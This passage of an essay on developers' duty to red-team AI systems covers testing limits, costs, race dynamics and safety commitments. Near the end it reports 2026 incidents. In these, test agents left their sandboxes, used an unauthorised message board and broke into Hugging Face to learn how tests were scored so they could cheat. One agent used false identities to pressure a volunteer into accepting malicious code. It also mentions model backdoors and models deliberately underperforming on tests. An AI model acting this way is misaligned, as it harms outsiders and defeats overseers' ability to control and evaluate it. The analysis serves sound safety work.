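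One person spending a minute on each of the 1.71 million tests would need about 14 working years. A computer running ten tests a second would finish in two days, so running them all may be expensive but is possible. However, the total grows quickly. Adding a 21st technique would create 190 new combinations, which would require another 285,000 tests.

Each combination also has many possible wordings. An email with ten places where the attacker could choose among five phrases has 5^10, or nearly 9.8 million, versions. If each of the 1.71 million tests had that many versions, there would be about 17 trillion tests, and the same computer would need more than 50,000 years to run them.

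Testing every class of attack takes far fewer tests than testing every instance. Fifty tests are enough to try each technique, language and harm at least once, because a single test can cover one of each, though they would miss nearly all the combinations. The 24 kinds of attack on the email assistant are also a manageable number. No developer can meet a duty to test every instance, but a competent firm can meet a duty to try several examples of every class if the classes aren't too narrow.

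Some foreseeable attacks may go undetected however many tests a developer runs. The University of Edinburgh's *Why AI is still a fragile and vulnerable technology*, a 2025 opinion piece, warns that someone can alter a handful of a model's trillions of parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and cause targeted, "essentially undetectable" trickery. Many companies adapt models that others trained, so they inherit any such alterations. Checking where a model came from and who could have changed it would probably help them more than testing the finished product.

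### What a clean result proves

Suppose the email firm's testers make 3,000 attempts to hijack the assistant and all of them fail. Such attacks could still succeed at a low rate, so the result does not show that hijacking is impossible.

If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When all of them do fail, statisticians often find the highest *p* for which that chance is at least 5%, and conclude with 95% confidence that the true success rate is no higher. For large *n*, this limit is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

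| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest success rate compatible with the result | Successes in a million tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 14% | 140,000 |
| 480 | About 0.6% | 6,200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

If 3,000 attacks all fail, the true success rate could be zero or high enough for 1,000 successes in a million tries. If the firm spreads 480 tests evenly over its 24 kinds of attack, it runs only 20 of each kind. Even if all 20 fail, that kind might still succeed about one time in seven. The tests are useful because they can show that very high success rates are unlikely, but they can't show that the assistant is secure.

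Even this modest bound holds only if real attacks resemble the tests. Sampling from a fixed list tells testers only about the attacks on that list, but criminals change their approach after each failure and keep whatever works. If the true success rate is 0.1%, a thief who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. He can then send the message that worked to every user of the assistant, and it may succeed almost every time until the firm notices.

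A low average error rate can therefore hide a large loss. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives *α* × *σ* × *λ* as a lower bound on the expected loss per request, where *α* is the fraction of requests that come from an attacker, *σ* is the probability that such a request gets a forbidden output past the filter, and *λ* is the minimum loss from each such output.

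Suppose that one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, half of these attacks succeed, and each success costs someone $10,000. Even if the filter never made a mistake with ordinary users, the expected loss would be at least 50 cents per request, or $5 million over ten million requests.

### A proof about perfect filters

The main result of Amer and colleagues' November 2026 preprint concerns whether a filter can ever be perfect. The filter is a program that reads each of a model's outputs and either blocks it or lets it through, and a policy determines which outputs it should block. A perfect filter blocks everything the policy forbids and nothing the policy permits. A filter can easily meet the first requirement alone by blocking everything, or the second alone by blocking nothing.

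Amer and colleagues prove that, for a model that can produce every possible text, a perfect filter exists only if an algorithm can decide whether the policy forbids any given text. If such an algorithm exists, the developer can use it as the filter.

The other half of the proof starts from the assumption that someone has a perfect filter and wants to know whether the policy forbids a certain text. They can search through the model's possible prompts and random choices until they find a pair that produces the text. The search must end, because the model can produce any text. They then check whether the filter blocks the text. Together, the search and the filter form an algorithm for deciding what the policy forbids, so if no such algorithm can exist, neither can a perfect filter.

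It is easy to write an algorithm that enforces a list of banned phrases, but no algorithm can perfectly enforce a policy against computer programs that do harm when run. For example, a program might carry out a long calculation and delete the user's files if the calculation ever finishes. To judge the program correctly, a filter would have to determine whether the calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every program. Any filter for such a policy will be wrong about infinitely many texts.

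The proof sets no minimum error rate, so it is less serious for developers than it sounds. The infinitely many mistakes could all involve texts that nobody is likely to produce. Amer and colleagues show that, for any given pattern of use, some filter blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted texts as rarely as anyone likes, though there is no general method for building it.

Real models also stop at a maximum length, so they have a finite number of possible outputs. A perfect filter therefore exists in principle, even if nobody knows how to build one. Some rules are easier to enforce by monitoring what a system does than by judging what it writes. To stop its assistant from sending anything to an address the user hasn't approved, the email firm can add a program that checks every attempt to send and blocks the forbidden ones. This works perfectly as long as every attempt goes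 through the program.

The proof is also about defending a system, not evaluating it. A tester doesn't need a perfect filter to discover that the existing one is bad, because a single failure is enough. If a program will eventually do harm, a tester who runs it for long enough will see the harm happen, but a tester who has seen no harm so far may never know whether the program is safe or just hasn't done harm yet. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made a similar point about ordinary software around 1970, when he wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

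Amer and colleagues call it an ethical failure to promise perfection in general, and a moral failure to avoid responsibility by citing either that promise or the impossibility of keeping it. They want people who write policies to state what error rate they will tolerate, for which uses and against which adversaries. The email firm could follow this advice by telling customers how many hijacks its testers attempted, what kinds they were and how skilled the testers were, instead of calling the assistant secure.

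### Assumptions behind an evaluation

A clean result is also only as reliable as the reasoning that connects the tests to the danger. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) examines how developers evaluate models for dangerous abilities. Evaluators list the ways a model could do harm, choose simpler tasks to stand in for the dangerous ones, and try to get the model to do them. If the model can't do the simpler tasks, they infer that it is unlikely to be dangerous. This inference rests on at least three assumptions.

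To test against every foreseeable attack, evaluators must think of every relevant threat. If the email firm never considers that a user's former partner might have the user's password, it won't learn what he could make the assistant do.

A model that fails the substitute tasks must also be one that would fail the real tasks they stand in for. Suppose the firm tests whether the assistant could usefully help with fraud by asking it to plan an entire scam. The assistant may fail because it loses track of the plan, yet still be very good at the one step a fraudster needs, such as finding the user's unpaid invoices.

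Finally, the evaluators must have drawn out everything the model can do, which is hard even for specialists with good access. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported in December that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network designed by UK AISI. The test had taken five months to build, and one of the models, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in just over five hours. UK AISI had switched off the usual safeguards and included no human defenders, so the result doesn't show that the models could do the same to a well-defended company. But the institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because it thought the models could probably do more. When a model passes the hardest available test, evaluators don't know how much more it can do.

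Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions when the danger comes from human misuse. Evaluators would have to understand the threats as well as the criminals do, but could make up for some gaps in their knowledge by using versions of the model that criminals can't get. They are much more doubtful about systems that might do harm without human direction, because such a system could find a way to cause harm that no human had considered, or deliberately perform badly in tests.

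Developers who use today's tests to predict the next model's abilities must also assume that warning signs will appear before the dangerous ability does, and early enough for someone to act. Barnett and Thiergart know of no method for predicting the size of the gap between warning signs and ability, or even whether there will be one.

Under one proposal, developers would still run evaluations whose assumptions nobody can justify, since the results may be informative, but they couldn't use them to argue that a system is safe. Regulators would require developers to publish and defend their assumptions, outside experts would review them, and development would halt if the defence was inadequate. An email firm could publish its assumptions voluntarily, but halting all its work over one weak assumption would be excessive if the worst likely outcome were spam.

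### Impossibility as an excuse

According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the institute's testers found ways to override the safeguards of every system they tested, although this was taking experts longer for some models. Developers who want to avoid testing can cite this result. A small firm, for example, may ask why it should look for weaknesses if even the best-funded companies can't build safeguards that survive expert attack.

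A firm can reduce a risk without eliminating it, and some firms do this much better than others. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that two models' safeguards withstood the tests, while testers broke those of the other two for under $300 each. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that developers already use. A developer can't credibly call a precaution impossible when its competitors have adopted it, although a small firm may have a better case that the precaution is unaffordable.

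The objection also works only against very demanding versions of the duty. The Edinburgh piece argues that the EU has set an "impossibly high bar" by requiring high-risk systems to be resilient against attack, if "resilient" is taken at face value. Article 15 sets a lower bar, requiring protection appropriate to the risk. The same issue arises when philosophers apply "ought implies can" to politics. Brennan and Southwood discuss the principle that if bringing about a communist utopia is infeasible, it is not something people ought to do. Someone could accept this and still think they ought to work for a fairer tax system.

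A developer that can't test against every foreseeable attack can still avoid breaking the duty by not releasing its system. Defenders of the full duty can therefore accept that "ought implies can" and still tell the developer to keep it off the market. Their position is consistent, but if "all" means every instance of an attack, no company could ever release a language model.

### Refusing to release what nobody can test

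Some critics accept a limited version of that conclusion. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2024 against trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do almost any intellectual task. In the abstract of their paper, they write that engineers can evaluate systems with specific applications by standard principles, but that an undefined system such as AGI "cannot be appropriately tested for safety."

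In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper, Jaiswal (2025) explains that Gebru and Torres extend this criticism to current systems that companies promote as able to perform any task. If nobody has said what a system is for, nobody can design tests to determine what people should and shouldn't use it for. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build well-defined systems instead. Their paper also links the pursuit of AGI to the history of eugenics. Ozy Brennan disputes this wider thesis in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, but the argument about testing doesn't depend on it.

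The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, shows how developers could define a system's purpose. She borrows the operational design domain from self-driving cars, which is a description of the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. A car that is safe on motorways in clear weather, for example, may not be safe on city streets in the snow. She argues that without such a description, the number of possible uses makes evaluating a general-purpose model "intractable".

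Khlaaf compares AI with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and nobody certifies a "generic" vehicle. A developer that wants to offer a model for medicine, law and finance should likewise assess the risks of each use separately. Khlaaf doesn't conclude that developers must first test their models for every conceivable task.

A narrower purpose can make testing much easier. If the email firm offered its assistant in one language instead of 50, and removed enough functions that only six of the 30 harms remained possible, the number of tests would fall from 1.71 million to 6,840 (1,140 × 6).

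However, attackers don't keep to the intended domain. A thief can write to an English-speaking user in Finnish, and if the model understands Finnish, it may follow his instructions. The firm must build the limits into the product, for example by making the assistant ignore messages in other languages, and then test whether the limits hold. Even a well-defined assistant could receive far too many different wordings for the firm to test them all. Gebru and Torres ask for appropriate tests, which needn't be exhaustive. A rule requiring exhaustive tests would have kept web browsers off the market, since nobody can try every page that a criminal might write.

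Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argue for a stricter rule that covers fewer systems. They say nobody should be permitted to build very capable agents that plan far ahead, because they think such agents would have an incentive to deceive people and resist human control, and that testing is unlikely to uncover these tendencies.

Their argument is stronger than the case for a general ban because it applies only where the harm could be extreme and the tests are likely to mislead. But it depends on a prediction about how future agents will behave, and regulators would need a way to recognise a sufficiently capable agent without relying on the same unreliable tests. It doesn't apply to an email assistant that follows a stranger's instructions, because testers can observe that failure.

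### Covering known attacks and disclosing the rest

A less drastic response is to require developers to test every known class of attack and to say publicly what they have left out. This fits the ACM code's call to strive for thoroughness, and developers can use the standard of reasonable care to decide when to stop testing each class.

Broad testing for a known danger is practical, even for outsiders. According to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026), the London group Tech Against Terrorism tested 134 models with 627 requests that a terrorist might make, so a large developer can hardly say that testing its own models is infeasible. Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to test how easily someone could remove a model's safety measures, to publish the results, and not to release a new model that fails a common test.

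One objection is that disclosure may do little for the people at risk. If the email firm publishes a page saying that it hasn't tested its system against the slow campaign of harmless messages, a security specialist might find the page useful, but most customers won't read it and their correspondents won't know it exists. A firm could also use the page as a substitute for testing. Disclosure therefore can't justify skipping a test that the firm could easily have run. It is more useful for attacks that no reasonable amount of testing would rule out, because it lets deployers add their own protections and shows outside researchers where to look.

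The firm could also treat the first release as an experiment. *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics*, a textbook chapter, proposes judging technologies with uncertain risks by principles borrowed from medical research, including welfare, autonomy and fairness. Following these principles, the email firm might start with a few hundred volunteers who understand the risk, watch for attacks, and be ready to shut the assistant down. People who email the volunteers would still be taking part without having agreed to, so the firm should also limit what the assistant can send.

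Learning from a small release makes sense when the likely failures are minor or reversible, but much less sense when they would be disastrous. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind write that for severe risks, "we cannot wait to observe them happening in the wild" before deciding how to respond. The email firm could learn from its volunteers that strangers can make the assistant misfile messages, and then fix the problem, but it shouldn't wait for an actual theft to learn that someone can empty 100,000 mailboxes at once.

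## What testing costs, and the harm it can do

A developer can object that even a feasible test costs too much. Figures published in 2025 and 2026 support this objection for tests done by skilled people, which are still expensive, but not for automated tests. A program can now try a great many attacks for a few hundred dollars.

### What developers pay

*AutoRISE* (2026), a paper on software that devises its own attacks on language models, reports that two runs cost $115.85 and took about 15 hours in total. Trying the resulting attacks on another model cost $1 to $3. *AgenticRed* (2026) puts one five-day run of a similar system at $500 to $1,000, mostly for renting graphics processors. Neither figure includes the researchers' salaries.

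A small budget buys good evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones. As calculated earlier, if *n* attempts all fail, the success rate is probably below about 3/*n*. If each attempt cost 10 cents, a developer would need $300 to show that attacks succeed less than once in 1,000 tries, $300,000 for once in a million and $300 million for once in a billion. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared eight sets of tests against a similar limit and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophes.

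Human testers cost more, though many work for little or nothing. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to break a new set of filters. It estimated that 339 people spent 3,700 hours trying, and it paid $55,000 to the four who completed every level. That comes to about $15 per hour of work across all participants.

Investigating a failure can cost even more. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers from two non-profit groups spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR took no payment, but the researchers used about $400,000 in free credits for running AI models, partly because they needed AI to help them read more than a thousand very long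 transcripts.

The cost of a whole testing campaign is harder to find. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions 141,006 test runs but not what they cost or how many staff hours they took. Anthropic's development spending is better known because the company published a prospectus in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Using the prospectus, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of the year. At that rate, Anthropic would spend $400,000 in about 18 minutes. The comparison is rough, since METR was working at a different company and Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its computing between these purposes.

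For a frontier developer, delay may cost far more than the tests. Anthropic's revenue in the same six months was $16.3 billion, or about $90 million a day. If a new model would raise that by 1%, a week's delay would cost about $6.3 million in revenue. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company's response to the breach came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure.

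Skipping tests can be expensive too. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the company may discover a model's abilities only after release, and may then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense."

### Who can afford it

A frontier developer can afford any test on this scale. Anthropic's revenue was $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

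A start-up such as the email firm can afford automated tests but may struggle to employ specialists. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues note in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) that red teams are expensive and that smaller companies may hire outside firms instead. A university group may have no testing budget, but it may already have suitable graphics processors, and the *AgenticRed* run needed only three. The group can also share its model with a few colleagues instead of releasing it to everyone.

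Publishers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are the least able to correct a mistake after release. If the email firm discovers a weakness after launch, it can shut the assistant down the same day. A publisher can release a better version but can't recall the old copies, and people who have them can remove the safeguards with further training. The publisher therefore needs to know before release what the model could do if someone retrained it to cause harm.

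In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model to run more safety tests. Before publishing the model in August, OpenAI's researchers trained it to be as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They concluded that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. Retraining a model takes more skill and computing than sending it hostile messages, so a small group that gives its model away may need an expensive test and have no income to pay for it.

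### Whether a small developer owes less

How much people must do to help others depends on what they can afford, so a poor student may give less to charity than a millionaire. But a courier who can't afford new brakes still may not drive on worn ones, and American courts generally don't accept lack of money as an excuse for carelessness. If testing is part of the duty not to harm, a start-up that can't afford a necessary test should postpone its release or remove the dangerous function.

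Small developers may still owe less testing, because they often expose fewer people to risk. In the invented figures for the email firm, the first round of hijacking tests cost $200,000 and was expected to save $960,000 across 100,000 users, or $9.60 per user. If the risk to each user were the same, the round would save only $9,600 at a firm with 1,000 users. That firm wouldn't owe the round, but it could still owe an automated run costing a few hundred dollars. The full round would be worth its cost once the firm had about 21,000 users.

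The smaller firm's users can fairly object that they get less protection from the same danger. The firm can partly answer them by disclosing how little it has tested and by requiring the user's approval before the assistant sends anything. A developer's income is also a poor guide to how many people it puts at risk, since three people with no revenue can publish a model that millions download.

A stricter rule would require every developer to run the tests a large company would run before releasing a system. This would protect those users better, but it would also keep many useful products from being released and leave the market to the richest companies. These drawbacks are a good reason to make testing cheaper, but they don't justify letting small developers release something ruinous.

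### Sharing the cost

Much of the cost of a test is in designing it. If a public institute spent $500,000 on a set of hijacking tests and 100 small firms used it, the design would cost $5,000 per firm. But attackers could study a published set, and developers could train their models to pass it, so the institute would need to keep some tests secret and add new ones regularly.

Rival developers could also test one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 pilot. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, recommends this and suggests that developers pool computing power so that smaller ones can run safety tests too. Companies worry that such cooperation might break antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. Felstead proposes new legal protections modelled on those for joint research, and clearer guidance from regulators.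 An agreement to pause development after a worrying result seems legally riskier than a shared set of tests, because a pause restricts what the companies produce.

Independent researchers often test released models without charging the developer, but companies can discourage them. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that leading companies' terms of service prohibited much of this work, and that some researchers had lost their accounts without warning. Others feared lawsuits or chose safer topics.

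Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules for reporting weaknesses. Companies would also protect these researchers' accounts, either by letting trusted universities and non-profits approve access or by offering a transparent appeals process. These protections would be a small burden for a developer, but they wouldn't replace testing before release, because most outsiders can't use a model until it is public.

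### Two firms and a race

Developers often say that they can't afford to be careful while their rivals are not. Suppose two firms are about to launch email assistants, and each expects to earn $10 million if they launch together. Testing costs a firm $2 million. If only one firm tests, the other launches first and takes $4 million of its earnings. Each untested assistant also leads to thefts that put people off such products, which costs both firms $3 million each. The firms would then earn:

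| | Firm B tests | Firm B skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A tests** | A: $8 million; B: $8 million | A: $1 million; B: $11 million |
| **Firm A skips testing** | A: $11 million; B: $1 million | A: $4 million; B: $4 million |

Firm A earns $3 million more by skipping the tests, whatever Firm B does, and the same is true for Firm B. If both consider only their own earnings, both skip and earn $4 million each, although each would have earned $8 million if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Felstead quotes a 2019 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues that describes a race to the bottom on AI safety in much the same way.

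The dilemma depends on how much a firm gains by launching first. If the gain were less than $1 million instead of $4 million, each firm would earn more by testing, whatever its rival did. The email firm may not lose many customers during a week of hijacking tests, but a frontier developer that tests for several months might lose its lead.

A penalty of more than $3 million for skipping the tests would also solve the problem, and repeated competition might too. A firm that skips once gains $3 million, but if its rival responds by giving up testing too, both earn $4 million less on each later release than if they had kept testing. Repeated competition solves the problem only if each firm can find out whether the other has tested, which is a reason to publish results or let outsiders check.

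The table leaves out the people whose money and letters the thieves steal. They gain nothing from the race, and a rival's carelessness doesn't weaken their claim against the firm that exposed them. Similarly, a factory owner who poisons a river is still responsible even if the factory upstream does it too.

The best excuse for not testing is that a careful firm might lose its customers to a more dangerous product. If testing costs forced the email firm to close and all its customers moved to an untested assistant, its care would have protected nobody. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz discusses a critic, Nathan Calvin, who lists "you can't do safety from second place" among the comments that trouble him about Anthropic. The claim may have some merit when a company is deciding whether to stop development altogether. But it is a weak reason to skip a test that takes a few hundred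 dollars or a few days, and every company in the race could use it to justify doing less.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. This fits the game fairly well, since a company can take the less demanding precaution alone but may need others to join it in the more demanding one.

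A company that takes this position owes the public a real effort to get its rivals to join in. It should offer to test if they do, and it should support a law that binds them all. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites its support for California's SB 53 and its delay of a model called Mythos as costly steps. But supporting a common rule helps only if the rule is good. Mowshowitz thought a leaked federal bill that Anthropic drafted was not clearly better than nothing, because it would override so much state law.

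### Tests that harmed outsiders

Testing can also harm people who are not involved in it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each found that AI agents had attacked real organisations or people during cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, with fewer safeguards than its products have. The agents weren't supposed to reach the internet or contact one another, but they did both. METR found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. Many had impossible tasks. They appear to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat.

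OpenAI could have stopped the attack earlier. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI later concluded that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

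After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic checked its own tests and found that its models had broken into three organisations, starting in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions.

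UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent created false identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and the institute has found no resulting harm. The institute warned that some of its instructions had wrongly suggested that the agents could succeed only by going beyond the task.

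Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, so the argument against imposing risks without consent applies to testing as well as to release. Some of the harm also happened only because of the tests. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the attacks, and OpenAI found that its usual product settings could make such behaviour more than 100 times rarer. It is therefore only partly convincing to defend these tests on the grounds that it is better to discover such behaviour before the public gets the model.

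These incidents don't justify releasing such models untested, because much of the danger came from mistakes the testers could have avoided. Since then, OpenAI has begun to require monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or evaluation. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. UK AISI now requires its testers to justify giving agents internet access and is adding checks that each task has a legitimate solution. Anthropic says test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system its models run in.

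So the duty to test comes with a duty to test safely, and both follow from the duty not to harm. The precautions make testing more expensive, and a developer should weigh any remaining danger to outsiders against the benefits of the test. If it can't run a hacking test safely, it should ask a better-equipped institute to do so, or keep the model off the market. The email firm's tests are much less dangerous. The firm can use invented mailboxes, block messages to real addresses and have someone watch, ready to stop the test.

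### Strain on testers

Some tests require people to read or view disturbing material for hours. Gillespie and colleagues compare red teamers with the content moderators who remove such material from social media, since both deal with graphic violence, child abuse and self-harm. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. Gillespie and colleagues don't measure how often red teamers suffer similar harm, but the comparison is a good reason to take precautions before anyone is harmed.

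The people who test AI systems often have little power to refuse the work. Employees may fear losing their jobs, and confidentiality agreements can stop them from complaining publicly. Companies also use contractors, often overseas, whose working conditions are harder to monitor. Some outside experts receive free use of a model or a line on their CV instead of money.

A developer can use software to sort the worst material, limit how long each person spends on it, provide counselling and let testers decline a subject without penalty. It should pay for these precautions as part of the test, because protecting customers by injuring badly paid testers only moves the harm to people with less power to object.

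### Publishing what testers find

A detailed report of a successful attack can help other developers fix the same weakness, but it can also teach criminals how to exploit it. Keeping everything secret is dangerous too, because people who need the information might never receive it. Longpre and colleagues found that unclear rules led some researchers to share results only with close contacts.

Security researchers usually deal with this by telling the maker and giving it time to fix the flaw before they publish. UK AISI did something similar when it told the software platform GitHub about the agents' activity there before publishing its account. With language models, the same attack may work on several companies' products, so a tester may need to warn all of them. Waiting helps less with open-weight models, because old copies stay vulnerable.

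If the email firm's testers found a message that reliably hijacked the assistant, the firm could tell the public what kind of attack it was, how often it worked and what it could do, without publishing the message. It could share the exact wording with the model's other users and with trusted researchers, who could check the fix and test their own products.

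## Whether developers test when no law makes them

Many developers may choose not to test their systems even if they can do so at a reasonable cost. That wouldn't remove any ethical duty to test, but such a duty protects the public only if companies act on it, and they often don't. Many of the largest developers have also promised to attack their own models before release, and those promises may oblige them to do so even if the arguments from risk, ignorance and ability fail.

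### How a promise binds

Suppose a law firm is thinking of buying the email assistant, and the email firm's founder promises it a week of hijacking tests before every update. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* explains why she must then run them, unless the law firm agrees to do without them or she has a special justification for not doing so. She has deliberately led the law firm to expect the tests, knowing that it wanted to be sure of them, and both sides understand this.

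The law firm can therefore release her from the promise, but she can't release herself by changing her mind or by finding that the tests cost more than she thought. If she had said only that she planned to run the tests, the law firm would have known that plans can change. She would then owe the firm a warning if she dropped the tests, but she probably wouldn't have to run them.

Scanlon's account does not easily explain why a promise binds when nobody believes it. David Owens argues in *Shaping the Normative Landscape* (2012) that a promise gives the other person authority over what the promiser does, and that people have reason to want this authority for its own sake. On his account, a company still owes an official the tests it promised, even if the official accepted the promise without expecting the company to keep it.

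### Promises to governments

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. One commitment was to have their own staff and independent experts attack new models before major public releases, with significant attention to weapons, hacking, models' use of tools, models that copy themselves, and social harms such as discrimination.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the promise doesn't specify how much red teaming is enough. The wording that the first seven companies signed also covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so a company slightly behind the leaders could release one model after another without the promise ever applying. The White House changed the wording when eight more companies joined, to cover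 any model more powerful than the company's own best.

It is also unclear who could release the companies from their promise, though they can't release themselves. If they made it to the government, a later president could release them. Donald Trump rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that this did not undo the commitments. If the companies made it to the public, nobody can ask every person for consent, though an elected government could perhaps consent on the public's behalf.

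The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. A company might argue that the recent state laws meet this condition, but this argument is weak because those laws don't require red teaming.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a few others joined later. They promised to assess their models' risks before release and to set thresholds at which they would consider those risks intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company was to publish a framework explaining how it would keep these promises.

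Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six companies that made the Seoul commitments but published no framework, including the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu. This is the clearest breach of those commitments, although it doesn't show that the companies failed to test their models.

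The most recent promise is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). No court can enforce it, but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

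He could be right, since a promise can create a duty even if no court would enforce it. But if the companies made this promise only to the White House, the White House could release them from it, perhaps in return for something that doesn't help the people at risk. Those people would have a stronger claim if the companies had made the promise to them.

The email firm signed none of these documents, so none of them binds it.

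### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, setting out levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level would require. In later versions, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If Anthropic couldn't build the safeguards in time, it would have to pause.

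Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. The company moved its most demanding safeguards into a list of industry-wide recommendations, which it said it could not commit to following alone.

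In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. The company often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had reached a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Governments had also acted more slowly than the company had hoped. For the most advanced models, it cited a report from the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a stored model against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

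Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends partly on what people could reasonably take the old policy to mean. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy had always contained an escape clause, which appeared in the footnotes. In the first version, the clause applied only in an extreme emergency. From the second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent protection.

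But many people seem to have understood it as binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them. One commenter on a post about the change wrote that Anthropic employees had told him the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. If his account is accurate, those employees gave him the kind of assurance Scanlon describes. The company could still question whether they had the authority to make promises for it.

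Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, preferred that Anthropic withdraw its pledge openly rather than break it silently later. Anthropic owed people at least that openness, because it let those who had relied on the pledge decide whether to leave the company, stop defending it or press for a law. But openness alone didn't release Anthropic from the pledge, just as a borrower who tells his lender in advance that he won't repay a loan still owes the money.

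The strongest defence is that a promise can stop being binding when keeping it would defeat its purpose. If pausing really would make a catastrophe more likely, the people Anthropic meant to protect would have reason to release it from its promise. That depends on a prediction about its competitors, which Anthropic made when the promise had become burdensome to keep. The prediction would have been more convincing if an independent body had agreed with it.

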